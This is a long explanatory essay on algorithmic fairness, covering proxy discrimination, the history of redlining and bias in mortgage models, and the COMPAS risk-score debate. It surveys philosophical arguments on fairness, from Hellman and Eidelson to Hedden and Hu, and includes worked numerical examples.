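They argue that sex, in the sense that matters for discrimination, is a social position made up partly of facts such as what work people expect you to do, what you are likely to study and how others take what you say. If so, it is a mistake to draw a causal arrow from sex to one of these facts, much as it would be to say that being a bachelor causes a man to be unmarried. We also couldn't ask how Anna would have fared as a man with all these facts unchanged, because they are part of being a woman. Hu says something similar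 about race. As Hellman reports the view, some of the correlations a model finds with being Black reveal what being Black socially consists in. On this view, a model that marks people down for those features isn't using a proxy for race, because the features are part of race itself.

The objection, if correct, weakens one of the main reasons to use causal methods. Phenomenal World (2019), an online magazine, describes the reasoning behind them. If race causes the decision, we have reason to suspect wrongful discrimination, and if it does not, other, perhaps legitimate, factors may explain the difference between the groups. But if some of those factors are part of race, the difference they explain is less clearly legitimate.

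The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replies that researchers can study discrimination causally without changing anyone's race or sex. In a typical experiment, they send employers identical résumés under names that signal different races and count the responses. This shows how employers react to the signal, whatever race itself may be. One could test Amazon's tool in the same way, by deleting the word "women's" from a résumé and running the model again.

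Weinberger's reply shows that experiments of this kind make sense even if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right about sex and race, but it doesn't establish which words count as signals of sex. "Women's" obviously does, but "executed" is less clear, and a degree in nursing is less clear still. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann can say that anyone who lists these signals relies on a theory of what sex is and a view about which reactions to it are unfair.

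For many practical purposes, it may not matter whether a feature is a proxy for the trait or part of it. Hellman gives the example of an employer who refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair. Wheelchair use may be a proxy for disability or an aspect of it, but either way we should treat the refusal as discrimination against disabled people. This reasoning applies when the feature would at least count as a proxy in her sense. She concedes that some features might be part of race or sex without meeting that standard, and the dispute would remain for those features.

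### What proxy detectors measure

Searching a model for proxies requires choosing one of these definitions, or at least a substitute that a computer can calculate. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two things a detector might look for. Proxy capacity concerns the link between a feature and the protected trait, and proxy use concerns whether the model uses that link. After Amazon's edit, the women's colleges still revealed who was a woman, so their proxy capacity was unchanged, but the models no longer used them.

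*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) measures a feature's capacity by how strongly the feature is related to membership in a demographic group. It rejects tests that involve the predicted outcome, because they tie a feature's status to one particular task. Prince and Schwarcz make the opposite choice, counting the Facebook group as a proxy precisely because of how it helps to predict claims. A developer can measure capacity without outcome data, and the method also offers a way to reduce a feature's capacity without removing the feature. But high capacity alone does not show that a model treats anybody worse, because a model may have a women's college among its inputs and give it no weight.

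*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) presents a method that tests for capacity and use together, by searching for a part of the model's calculation that strongly predicts the protected trait and also affects the result. This requires access to the inside of the model, but it can find a combination of verbs that no one thought of as a proxy. A person then judges whether the use is acceptable, and if it isn't, the program rewrites that part of the model. The method doesn't identify why a feature predicts the trait, so it treats a postcode shaped by segregation the same way as a Facebook group shaped by a gene, and any distinction between them has to be made by the person judging.

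In Swisher, *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, a proposal for reforming American civil rights law, the test ignores individual features and examines only the model's output. It uses mutual information, a quantity that measures how much you learn about one thing by being told another:

I = sum over all combinations of p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here x is the trait and y is the output. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. In Swisher's example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. If race and recommendation were unrelated, each of the four combinations would make up 25 per cent of the pool, but two make up 40 per cent each and two make up 10 per cent each. The result is about 0.278 bits, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means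 that one could infer race with certainty from the recommendation. Swisher suggests that the law might presume discrimination above, say, 0.1 bits.

The test catches combinations of features that look harmless individually, and a plaintiff need not identify which feature caused the disparity. But it measures only how unequal the output is, so the figure would be the same whether the model relied on postcodes or on an exam that the job really required. The reason for the disparity is considered at a later stage, when the employer may try to justify it.

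The suggested ceiling also fails for tools that select only a few people. One of Dastin's sources said Amazon wanted to feed in 100 résumés and get back the best five. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and a tool recommends 50 of them, all men. The mutual information between sex and recommendation is only about 0.05 bits, because most applicants of both sexes are not recommended, so the tool would pass despite recommending no women. Swisher expects agencies and courts to adjust the ceiling with experience, and for hiring they would have to make it depend on how many people the tool selects.

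*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* instead proposes comparing the available decision tools and preferring the one with the least total "proxy power". This gives companies a reason to look for better tools. As Swisher notes, the article also recommends that lawmakers cap proxy power, so even the tool with the least could still fail.

A developer can't tell from any of these measurements which proxies to give up. Johnson's earlier paper *Algorithmic Bias* argues that the proxy problem has no purely algorithmic solution, and that discouraging reliance on proxies risks making judgments less accurate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a stronger conclusion from the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, that only a loss of overall accuracy can ensure that decisions don't systematically disadvantage protected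 groups. For a lender with good records of who repaid, that loss may mean worse predictions of who will repay. But Amazon's models learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men, so a model without the college penalty might have matched those records less closely without being any worse at finding engineers.

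## Mortgage models that are not told the borrower's race

American mortgage lenders once deliberately used neighbourhoods as a proxy for race, so a bank could turn Black families away by address without asking about race. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities by lending risk. Its surveyors recorded the race of the residents and gave nearly every Black neighbourhood the lowest grade, which they marked in red on their maps. Refusing loans to whole districts became known as redlining. Historians disagree about how much private lenders relied on these maps, but the Federal Housing Administration, which insures lenders against default, also avoided insuring loans in Black neighbourhoods.

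Congress banned racial discrimination in home loans with the Fair Housing Act of 1968. By then many Black families had missed decades of rising house prices and had less wealth to pass on to their children.

The designers of a modern underwriting model usually want to predict who will default, not to exclude anyone. They use income, debts, savings and credit history, which are plainly relevant. But past exclusion affects these figures, so a model can treat Black applicants worse on average even if its data are accurate.

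### What happens when lenders take race out

A regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders from considering race when they assess creditworthiness. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) simulated how much difference such a rule makes. They started from real mortgage applications in the Boston area in 1990. The records showed whether the lender had approved the loan but not whether the borrower repaid, so Gillis and Spiess estimated default probabilities from the approvals and adjusted the estimates to match overall default rates from other research. They trained a model on 2,000 simulated borrowers, with about fifty variables each, and tested it on 2,000 new ones.

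The first version of Gillis and Spiess's model used race, and it predicted different default rates for white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. Much of the difference remained when they removed race. When they also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

Removing race alone changed little, partly because Gillis and Spiess assumed that race had no effect on default beyond the other variables. The last version is more informative because it shows how little a regulator might achieve by deleting the most suspicious inputs. The remaining variables could still predict default, either directly or as proxies for the ten that were removed. Since the defaults were simulated, the size of the gap is not evidence about real borrowers.

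Gillis and Spiess also explain how removing race can widen a gap. Credit agencies may give less weight to good payments on loans from smaller finance companies, which minority borrowers use more often. Suppose that, among applicants with a credit score of 620, 10 per cent of white borrowers default but only 6 per cent of Black borrowers do, because the score overlooks some of the Black borrowers' good payments. If four-fifths of these applicants are white, a model that is not told race predicts a default rate of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 per cent for everyone. A model that used race would predict 6 per cent for the Black applicants, and they would get better terms.

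### Flexibility or guessing race

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) used data on American mortgages to compare traditional models of default with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the newer models. In a simple simulation of the credit market, machine learning also widened differences in interest rates between and within racial groups.

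This could happen in two ways. The newer model might combine many features to infer a borrower's race, as an insurance model that isn't given a customer's sex can infer it from occupation and type of car. Or it might just be more flexible, and so better fit the real relationship between, say, debt and default.

Making a model more flexible can by itself hurt a group. Suppose equal numbers of borrowers have light, moderate and heavy debts, and their default rates are 2, 4 and 12 per cent respectively. A model that can only fit a straight line predicts 1, 6 and 11 per cent, while a flexible model predicts the correct rates. Switching to the flexible model lowers the predicted risk of borrowers with moderate debts and raises it for the others. If minority borrowers more often have heavy debts and less often moderate ones, their predicted risk rises on average, even though the model is not using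 debt as a proxy for race.

Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change in interest rates to the new model's flexibility. If proxies for race had caused most of it, lenders could in principle remove them and keep the better model. But a ban on proxies wouldn't help the heavily indebted borrowers in the example, because the new model corrects the old one's underestimate of their risk.

### Gaps in price and gaps in approval

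Borrowers can also pay different prices for reasons that have nothing to do with default. Two government-backed companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, buy mortgages from lenders and take on the risk that borrowers won't repay. They charge lenders for this according to set criteria, mainly the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. If two borrowers are alike in these respects, the lender can't use credit risk to justify charging one of them more.

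In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) used this arrangement to look for discrimination and found that Latino and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more than other borrowers on loans to buy a house and 3.6 more on loans to refinance one. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the larger gap comes to about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan. They estimated the total cost to these borrowers at $765 million a year, but revised this to more than $450 million in the published version of 2022.

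They also compared conventional lenders with FinTech lenders, which process applications largely online. On loans backed by the two companies, the gaps were about the same for both types of lender. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, the gap was smaller at FinTech lenders between 2009 and 2015, and again for refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Removing the loan officer therefore reduced the gap in only part of the market.

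One reason may be that lenders can profit from charging more to people who are unlikely to compare offers. An algorithm can identify these people as well as a broker can. Around 2008, American courts heard a series of cases in which brokers could add to a lender's base rate and Black and Hispanic borrowers paid more. According to Gillis and Spiess, the courts could not work out why brokers had set particular prices, so they examined the policy that gave brokers this discretion. By contrast, a regulator can test the prices a formula produces before the lender charges anyone.

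Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied confidential data on mortgage applications, including recommendations from automated underwriting systems that did not use race. These systems approved minority applicants less often, and minority applicants also tended to have lower credit scores and more debt relative to their assets. Risk factors in the data explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals. The automated recommendations suggest that risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of the remaining gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that unequal treatment of similar applicants has recently contributed less to the overall gap than earlier studies suggested.

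This doesn't contradict Bartlett and colleagues, since a lender can be equally willing to approve two people and still charge them different rates. The study also covers only people who applied. As ABA Banking Journal reports, the researchers acknowledged that lenders may unfairly discourage some people from applying. They added that lenders might behave worse if the government relaxed enforcement of fair lending rules.

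If most of the approval gap comes from differences in credit scores and debts, using better data and hiding race more strictly from the model will not remove most of it. A Black applicant may still object that her credit score and debts are worse because of how lenders and employers treated her and her parents.

### Hellman's argument from compounding

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that this objection has moral force even if every figure in the application is correct. Her example is Darnell, who wants a loan to buy a house. Employers have passed him over because of his race, so he earns less than he otherwise would, and his low pay has damaged his credit history. The argument can be set out in five premises:

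1. Employers wronged Darnell, and his low income and poor credit history are effects of that wrong.
2. If the lender refuses him because of his income or credit history, it takes those effects as its reason.
3. The refusal adds to the harm of the original wrong, because he now lacks a house as well as a fair salary.
4. Anyone who takes a wrong or its direct effects as a reason for acting, and in doing so adds to the victim's harm, compounds the injustice.
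5. If an act would compound an injustice, that is a moral reason against doing it.

It follows that the lender has a moral reason not to refuse Darnell.

Both conditions in the fourth premise matter. Suppose a shop is struggling after a robbery and a competitor opens down the street. The competitor adds to the harm of the robbery, but he doesn't compound the injustice unless he opened there because of the robbery or the trouble it caused.

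Hellman supports the fifth premise mainly with an example about life insurance. Amy's partner has abused her, and women who have suffered abuse are more likely to die during the policy's term. An insurer that charges her more for this reason is pricing the risk accurately. Hellman expects most people to feel that the insurer should still hesitate, because it would be charging Amy more because of what her abuser did.

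The conclusion gives only a reason against an act, and other reasons can outweigh it. Hellman considers someone whose partner is violent partly because he suffered abuse himself. Leaving him would add to the harm of that abuse, but the danger is a much stronger reason to leave. Lenders also have good reasons to want their money back. Hellman accepts that her principle may make a difference only for applicants who narrowly miss the requirements.

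Hellman's argument can still apply when a lender chooses different inputs. In her example, the lender replaces salary with credit history, health and marital status. Darnell may do badly on all of these too, because discrimination can damage people's health and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. Hellman doesn't want lenders to give up on new data, which could help people whom older methods excluded, but she argues that developers have to search deliberately for predictors that past injustice has affected less.

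### Eidelson's doubts

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) agrees that accurate predictions can be morally troubling but doubts that compounding injustice is a wrong of its own. He thinks other concerns explain our reactions to Hellman's examples.

One of these, which he calls "prioritarian regard", resembles Lippert-Rasmussen's view that harm matters more when the victim is already undeservedly badly off. It is a reason not to charge Amy more, but it would be just as strong a reason if she had a serious illness that nobody had caused.

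The other is a concern about what people express when they use an injustice. An insurer that turns domestic abuse into a pricing variable can seem to accept the abuse as normal. Eidelson thinks this would explain some of our unease even if the person affected had not been a victim. Suppose an employer turns away a wealthy woman who has recently immigrated from Africa, because of a generalisation about Black applicants that is true only because of racial injustice in America. The decision seems objectionable for much the same reason as the insurer's, even though she has suffered little injustice for the employer to add to.

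Eidelson then removes both concerns from the example. Before deciding whom to release early, a state gives prisoners a personality test that predicts violence. Childhood abuse has made one prisoner's personality more violent, and he fails. The state isn't using the abuse itself, because the test would predict violence just as well in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for his situation and equally dangerous.

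Income is like the personality test in this respect. People with low incomes would find it harder to repay a mortgage even in a perfectly just society, so a lender that uses Darnell's income isn't profiting from discrimination. A postcode might be different if loans in a district go bad mainly because decades of redlining ruined its houses, since the postcode would then be useful to the lender because of that injustice. Eidelson's account could therefore support an objection to using the postcode, even if it gives Darnell no objection to the use of his income.

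Hellman can reply that the lender chose which facts to count and is still using the effects of a wrong, even if it doesn't think of them that way. Eidelson answers that a lender who looks only at income has no attitude towards the discrimination behind it, and may not know about it. He reports that Hellman, in her published reply, still sees a wrong here and suspects that their intuitions differ. If Amy's case seems worse than that of a woman with an equally dangerous illness, even after allowing for what the insurer's policy expresses, then Hellman has identified something that Eidelson leaves out.

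### Patterned inequality

Eidelson's own objection concerns the future effects of inequality, which he argues does extra damage when it follows a visible trait such as race. He calls this patterned inequality. Part of the damage comes from self-confirming stereotypes, as in Coate and Loury's model of workers who don't train because employers expect them not to. Segregation adds to the damage because one person's bad luck also affects relatives and neighbours who have little to spare. Stigma makes other people less willing to help, which Eidelson illustrates by contrasting the punitive American response to crack cocaine in Black communities with the response to opioid addiction in white ones.

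If Black families have less wealth, a lender that accurately picks the safest borrowers will give them fewer mortgages, and their children will have less wealth in turn. Eidelson adds that imperfect predictions make this worse. Among applicants who would make every payment, Black applicants are likely to have more in common with past defaulters than white applicants do. A lender that approves only the safest-looking applicants will therefore reject a larger share of the reliable Black borrowers than of the reliable white ones.

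This argument doesn't depend on history, since Eidelson would see just as much reason to reduce the same racial pattern if it had come about innocently. He also isn't arguing that the lender wrongs Darnell personally. On his view, Darnell has a claim under anti-discrimination law because giving him a loan would improve the pattern, and other people who are just as badly off may have no such claim.

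Darnell might find this an odd account of his complaint. He thinks something unfair has happened to him, but in Eidelson's argument he is one of many people whose loans would make society better. Eidelson allows that some discrimination wrongs people individually, for instance by failing to respect them, but an accurate income check needn't do that.

### Two applicants with the same low income

Suppose Darnell and Colin, who is white, each earn $45,000 and have the same savings. Discrimination kept Darnell's pay down, while Colin lost years of work to an illness that was nobody's fault. The model gives each of them a 12 per cent chance of default, and the lender refuses loans to everyone above 10 per cent.

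Hellman's argument gives the lender a reason to approve Darnell but no reason to approve Colin, because Colin suffered a misfortune and nobody wronged him. Hellman is open to extending her principle to misfortune. She understands why someone might not want a parole board to hold it against a prisoner that his father and brother are also in prison. But if misfortune matters as much as injustice, Darnell and Colin have the same claim. The principle would then protect anyone who is poor through no fault of his own, and it would no longer help explain why discrimination law singles out race and sex.

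Eidelson thinks the lender owes Darnell and Colin the same as individuals, because they are equally badly off and equally risky. But he thinks it has an extra reason to approve Darnell, because refusing him helps keep Black families poorer than white ones. Colin could complain that this makes his prospects depend on his race. Eidelson claims only that helping Colin wouldn't reduce the damage that racial patterns do, not that he deserves help less.

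If the histories were swapped, so that Darnell fell ill and a vindictive boss cheated Colin out of a promotion, Hellman's principle would favour Colin, but Eidelson's concern would still favour Darnell. Discrimination law usually matches Eidelson's view here, since it protects people by group, regardless of how each of them became poor. That is good evidence for his theory as an account of the law, but weaker evidence about what the lender owes these two men, because a law that required investigating everyone's past would be unworkable even if the past mattered morally.

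A real lender would have the same problem, because the application shows an income of $45,000 but not the reason for it. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the more likely it is that injustice explains an applicant's figures, the stronger the reason not to refuse him. Suppose injustice explains the low incomes of 70 per cent of Black applicants in this position and 20 per cent of white ones. The lender then has a stronger reason to approve Darnell than Colin, whichever version of the story is true.

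This result is awkward for Hellman's view because her principle is supposed to concern what happened to a particular person, but the lender can apply it only by using Darnell's race as evidence about his past. That is statistical discrimination in his favour, and it would also favour the wealthy immigrant in Eidelson's example if she applied on a low income. American lenders are not allowed to use race this way. They could instead raise the cutoff to 12 per cent for everybody, which would approve both men, or look for predictors that depend less on past injustice.

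Although Eidelson's lender doesn't need to know how anyone became poor, it must predict how its lending will affect racial inequality, which may be harder than predicting whether Darnell will repay.

### Whether a refusal protects the borrower

A lender might say it does Darnell a favour by refusing a loan he probably can't repay. Someone who defaults can lose the house, the deposit and the chance of borrowing again for years. Eidelson takes this seriously. If a bank relaxed its criteria and many of the new borrowers ended up in foreclosure or bankruptcy, racial inequality might get worse, and his argument would then support the stricter criteria. The third premise of Hellman's argument would be false if the loan would have left Darnell worse off, because refusing it would not add to the harm he has suffered.

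But at a 12 per cent risk, Darnell will probably repay. Suppose a successful mortgage improves a borrower's life by 1 unit and a default worsens it by 5. Among 100 borrowers like Darnell, 88 gain and 12 lose, for a net benefit of 88 − 60 = 28 units. If the risk were 20 per cent, the net benefit would be 80 − 100 = −20. The loans do more good than harm if the risk is below about 17 per cent. A lender has no particular reason to use that cutoff, because it chooses one based on its own profits and losses. It may refuse loans that would help borrowers, and if it can recover its money by selling the house, it may also approve loans that would harm them.

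The defence also doesn't justify charging Darnell more. A higher interest rate raises his monthly payments and makes it harder for him to keep the house. Because the lender can't tell in advance which 12 borrowers will default, it can protect them only by also refusing the 88 who would have repaid. Darnell could reasonably ask to decide for himself whether to risk default.

### Who should pay

If lenders approve more people like Darnell, someone has to pay for the extra defaults. A single lender that does this alone will lose its safest customers to cheaper competitors, just as an insurer loses the nurses if it stops charging by occupation. Hellman sees the same problem for a life insurer that charges Amy the ordinary price. Her solution is a law that binds every insurer. More than forty American states already forbid at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic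 violence. A similar rule for lenders would spread the cost over all borrowers, including many who are poor.

The case for making the state pay is stronger than the case for making the lender pay. Federal agencies took part in redlining, whereas a lender founded ten years ago did not. The state can also help people who would not benefit from any change in lending. If the lender raises its cutoff from 10 to 12 per cent, it helps people who only just missed out, but those with no savings still can't get a mortgage. Eidelson similarly argues that an employer who cared only about the worst off might do better to give them the money that a more inclusive hiring policy would cost. He cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who notes that cash reparations would be a better form of rough compensation than affirmative action.

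Enough cash to rebuild Darnell's savings might also bring his risk of default below 10 per cent, so the lender could approve him without losing money or changing its model. But cash might do less to reduce segregation and stereotypes, which are a large part of Eidelson's concern. The state could also guarantee loans for people whose risk is just above the cutoff. Taxpayers would cover the losses, and more Black families could buy houses in places where few now live.

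Hellman separates the duty to repair past injustice from the duty not to add to it, and she thinks lenders have the second duty whatever the state does about the first. A lender can meet part of this duty without giving up any accuracy. If two models predict default equally well, it can use the one that refuses fewer Black applicants who would have repaid. The lender has to know its applicants' race to make the comparison, but the model itself doesn't need race as an input.

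## COMPAS and the measures of fairness

A lender compares error rates when it counts how many reliable Black and white borrowers its model turns away. In 2016 a comparison of error rates started a long argument about COMPAS, a risk score that American courts consult when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. Both sides used records from the same Florida county, but they disagreed about which figures had to be equal for the score to be fair. Researchers soon proved that no realistic score could make all of them equal.

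COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software from Northpointe, now Equivant, that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It calculates the score from the defendant's answers to questions about their earlier arrests, work, housing, drug use and personality, and about crime among their friends and relatives. None of the questions are about race. Scores up to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

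### What the reporters counted

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Through a public records request, reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to hold in jail before trial, so they kept only the scores from pretrial assessments. They then searched court records to see who faced a new charge within two years, ignoring traffic tickets. An arrest or charge is a flawed record of crime, but Northpointe's own research also relied on one. The reporters grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide says both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores.

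| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica's 2016 article *Machine Bias* reported that COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of the white defendants who did not reoffend. The opposite mistake was more common with white defendants. COMPAS had rated 48 per cent of the white reoffenders as low risk, compared with 28 per cent of the Black reoffenders. The article, which made these findings famous, concluded that the formula was "particularly likely to falsely flag black defendants as future criminals".

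Northpointe replied that ProPublica had looked at the wrong figures. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Other researchers found that, at each score, Black and white defendants reoffended at about the same rate.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data set contained too many reoffenders, a mistake neither side noticed at first. Correcting it lowers the share of people who reoffended within two years from 45 to 36 per cent, but hardly changes the error rates. The extra reoffenders don't affect the error rate for people who did not reoffend, and if COMPAS rated them much like other reoffenders, they don't affect the rate for reoffenders either. They do inflate the share of higher-risk defendants who went on to reoffend, on which Northpointe's defence relied, but they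 do so for both groups.

### What each measure compares

The simplest measure is equal selection rates, also called statistical parity, which requires a tool to flag the same share of each group. COMPAS flagged 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white ones. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets this measure aside because it is hard to justify for predictions of crime. Even a tool that made no mistakes would fail this measure if the groups reoffended at different rates.

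Northpointe defended COMPAS using equal predictive value. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 63 and 59 per cent for the two groups. Calibration within groups applies the same idea to every score instead of one cutoff. Its strict form requires, for example, that 70 per cent of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have the outcome. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and aren't probabilities, so researchers tested a weaker form, which requires only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Calibrated scores can still give unequal predictive values. If most flagged people in one group score 5 and most in the other score 9, a larger share of those flagged in the second group will reoffend.

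ProPublica's complaint was about error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it fails to flag. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead describes the false positive rate as a share of everyone the tool flagged. On that definition, the rates for COMPAS would be 37 per cent for Black defendants and 41 per cent for white defendants, so white defendants would seem to have the stronger complaint.

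When ProPublica's reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10 as "higher risk," Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to have received such a score. The reporters' original cutoff was lower, and some critics thought it was too low. Chouldechova also found large gaps in the error rates at higher cutoffs and explained why they persisted.

### Why the measures conflict

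Chouldechova's explanation is an identity that holds for any tool that flags people. Take a group of N people with a base rate of p, meaning that a share p of them will reoffend. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. The tool correctly flags p·(1 − FNR)·N people. These make up a share PPV of everyone it flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of people it wrongly flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)·N people who will not reoffend gives

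FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of the first group will reoffend and a quarter of the second. In the first group, it correctly flags 300 of the 500 future reoffenders. Those 300 must be 60 per cent of everyone flagged, so it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In the second group, it correctly flags 150 people and wrongly flags 100 of the 750 who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 13.3 per cent. The difference in base rates produces this gap even though nobody treated the groups differently.

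In ProPublica's data the base rates of reoffending were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate for white defendants as it had for Black ones, the lower base rate alone would have given them a false positive rate of 27 per cent, close to the actual 23. Northpointe could have equalised the false positive rates by bringing the Black rate down to 23 per cent, but with the same PPV, COMPAS would then have missed 62 per cent of Black reoffenders instead of 28.

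Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions: the scores are calibrated within groups, the people who will reoffend have the same average score in each group, and so do the people who will not. The conflict between these conditions takes only a little algebra to see. Let x be the average score of the people who will not reoffend and y the average score of those who will. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the whole group equals its base rate:

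p = (1 − p)·x + p·y, and therefore p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be too. The only exception is when x is 0 and y is 1, which means that the score predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Even when the base rates are equal, a score can fail to meet the conditions. Giving everybody the same score would then meet all three, but it wouldn't help a judge decide whom to release.

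These results also apply to a judge who estimates risks in her head. They don't apply to every measure, though. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose "spanning", a weaker condition related to calibration that can be met together with equal error rates outside trivial cases. A conflict between statistics is also a conflict about fairness only if fairness requires those statistics to be equal across groups.

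### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven measures and argues that fairness requires at most one of them, calibration within groups. He looks for an algorithm that is obviously fair and checks which measures it fails, because fairness doesn't require a measure that a fair algorithm can fail.

Imagine that each person receives a biased coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into room A or room B, and an algorithm has to predict whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on each label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. It doesn't use the rooms in its predictions, and a coin's label isn't a proxy for a room. No other method could be expected to do as well.

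Suppose that in room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, there are 10 heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. The results still differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predictive value of "heads" | 75% | 60% |
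| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm is less accurate in room B because the coins there are close to fair and therefore harder to predict. It fails ten of Hedden's eleven measures, although it treats nobody unfairly for being in room B. It satisfies only calibration, because people with the same label have the same chance of heads in either room.

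Hedden's conclusion concerns only unfairness to individuals because of their group, and Hedden reads "because" causally, since an algorithm has no motives. Even if Hedden is right, calibration may not be enough for fairness, and failing one of the other measures may be evidence that something is wrong. Hedden also grants that rooms are unlike races, which have a history of oppression and influence people's lives. But even one artificial counterexample shows that a condition isn't necessary.

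The argument for calibration is that, without it, a risk score of 7 would be stronger evidence against a member of one group than against a member of another. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* doubts that even this difference makes a procedure unfair, and argues that nobody thinks so in ordinary hiring. An employer's interview ratings may well predict later performance somewhat better for one group of applicants than for another, and most people would want to know more before calling the interviews biased.

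### Which group a score should be calibrated for

The philosopher Lily Hu, who also questioned the counterfactual test for discrimination, attacks the idea that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and a score can be calibrated for some of these groups and not for others. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, gives the example of eight equally large groups of people who all have a risk score of 8. The table lists how many in each group go on to have the outcome:

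| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Among people with a score of 8, the average risk is 80 per cent for both Black and white people and for every age, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the average is 92.5 per cent for men and 67.5 per cent for women. Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Her risk is 80 per cent if we group her by race, 67.5 per cent if we group her by sex, and 70 per cent if we consider her race, age and sex together. Calibration by race establishes what her score means only if race is the right way to group her. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right group the reference class problem, and it has no generally accepted solution.

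COMPAS had this defect. ProPublica found that 61 per cent of the men COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but 48 per cent of the women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. A judge who trusted the score because it was calibrated by race would have overestimated the risk that women posed.

Computer scientists have responded with multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated for a large collection of overlapping groups. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* presents it as a way of keeping a model consistent with evidence from many reference classes at once. Hu accepts that this can improve predictions, but any imperfect score will still be miscalibrated for some group, at least the group of people it gets wrong. Calibration would also be unnecessary if we knew the right reference class for each defendant, because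 we could then look up her risk directly.

Hedden could answer that calibration by race was only meant to rule out unfairness because of race, not to make every score of 8 equivalent. That seems a fair defence of the measure, but it gives up much of what made calibration look special. The judge can no longer take Emily's score at face value and needs another argument for checking calibration by race and sex before, say, height. The obvious argument appeals to the history and social position of those groups, which Hedden's rooms leave out.

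### Groups with a history

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, take this history into account. On their principle, a model is unjust if its developers could make it work better for systematically disadvantaged groups without making it disproportionately worse for advantaged ones. They agree with Hedden that the coin algorithm wrongs nobody. Room B does worse by innocent accident, nothing is at stake, and nobody has oppressed the people in it. But they think the example seems fair only because Hedden has removed what makes real predictions unjust. It would seem less fair if the same people had to play repeatedly, with rewards for the winners and burdens for the losers, and even less fair if the people in room B had already suffered injustice.

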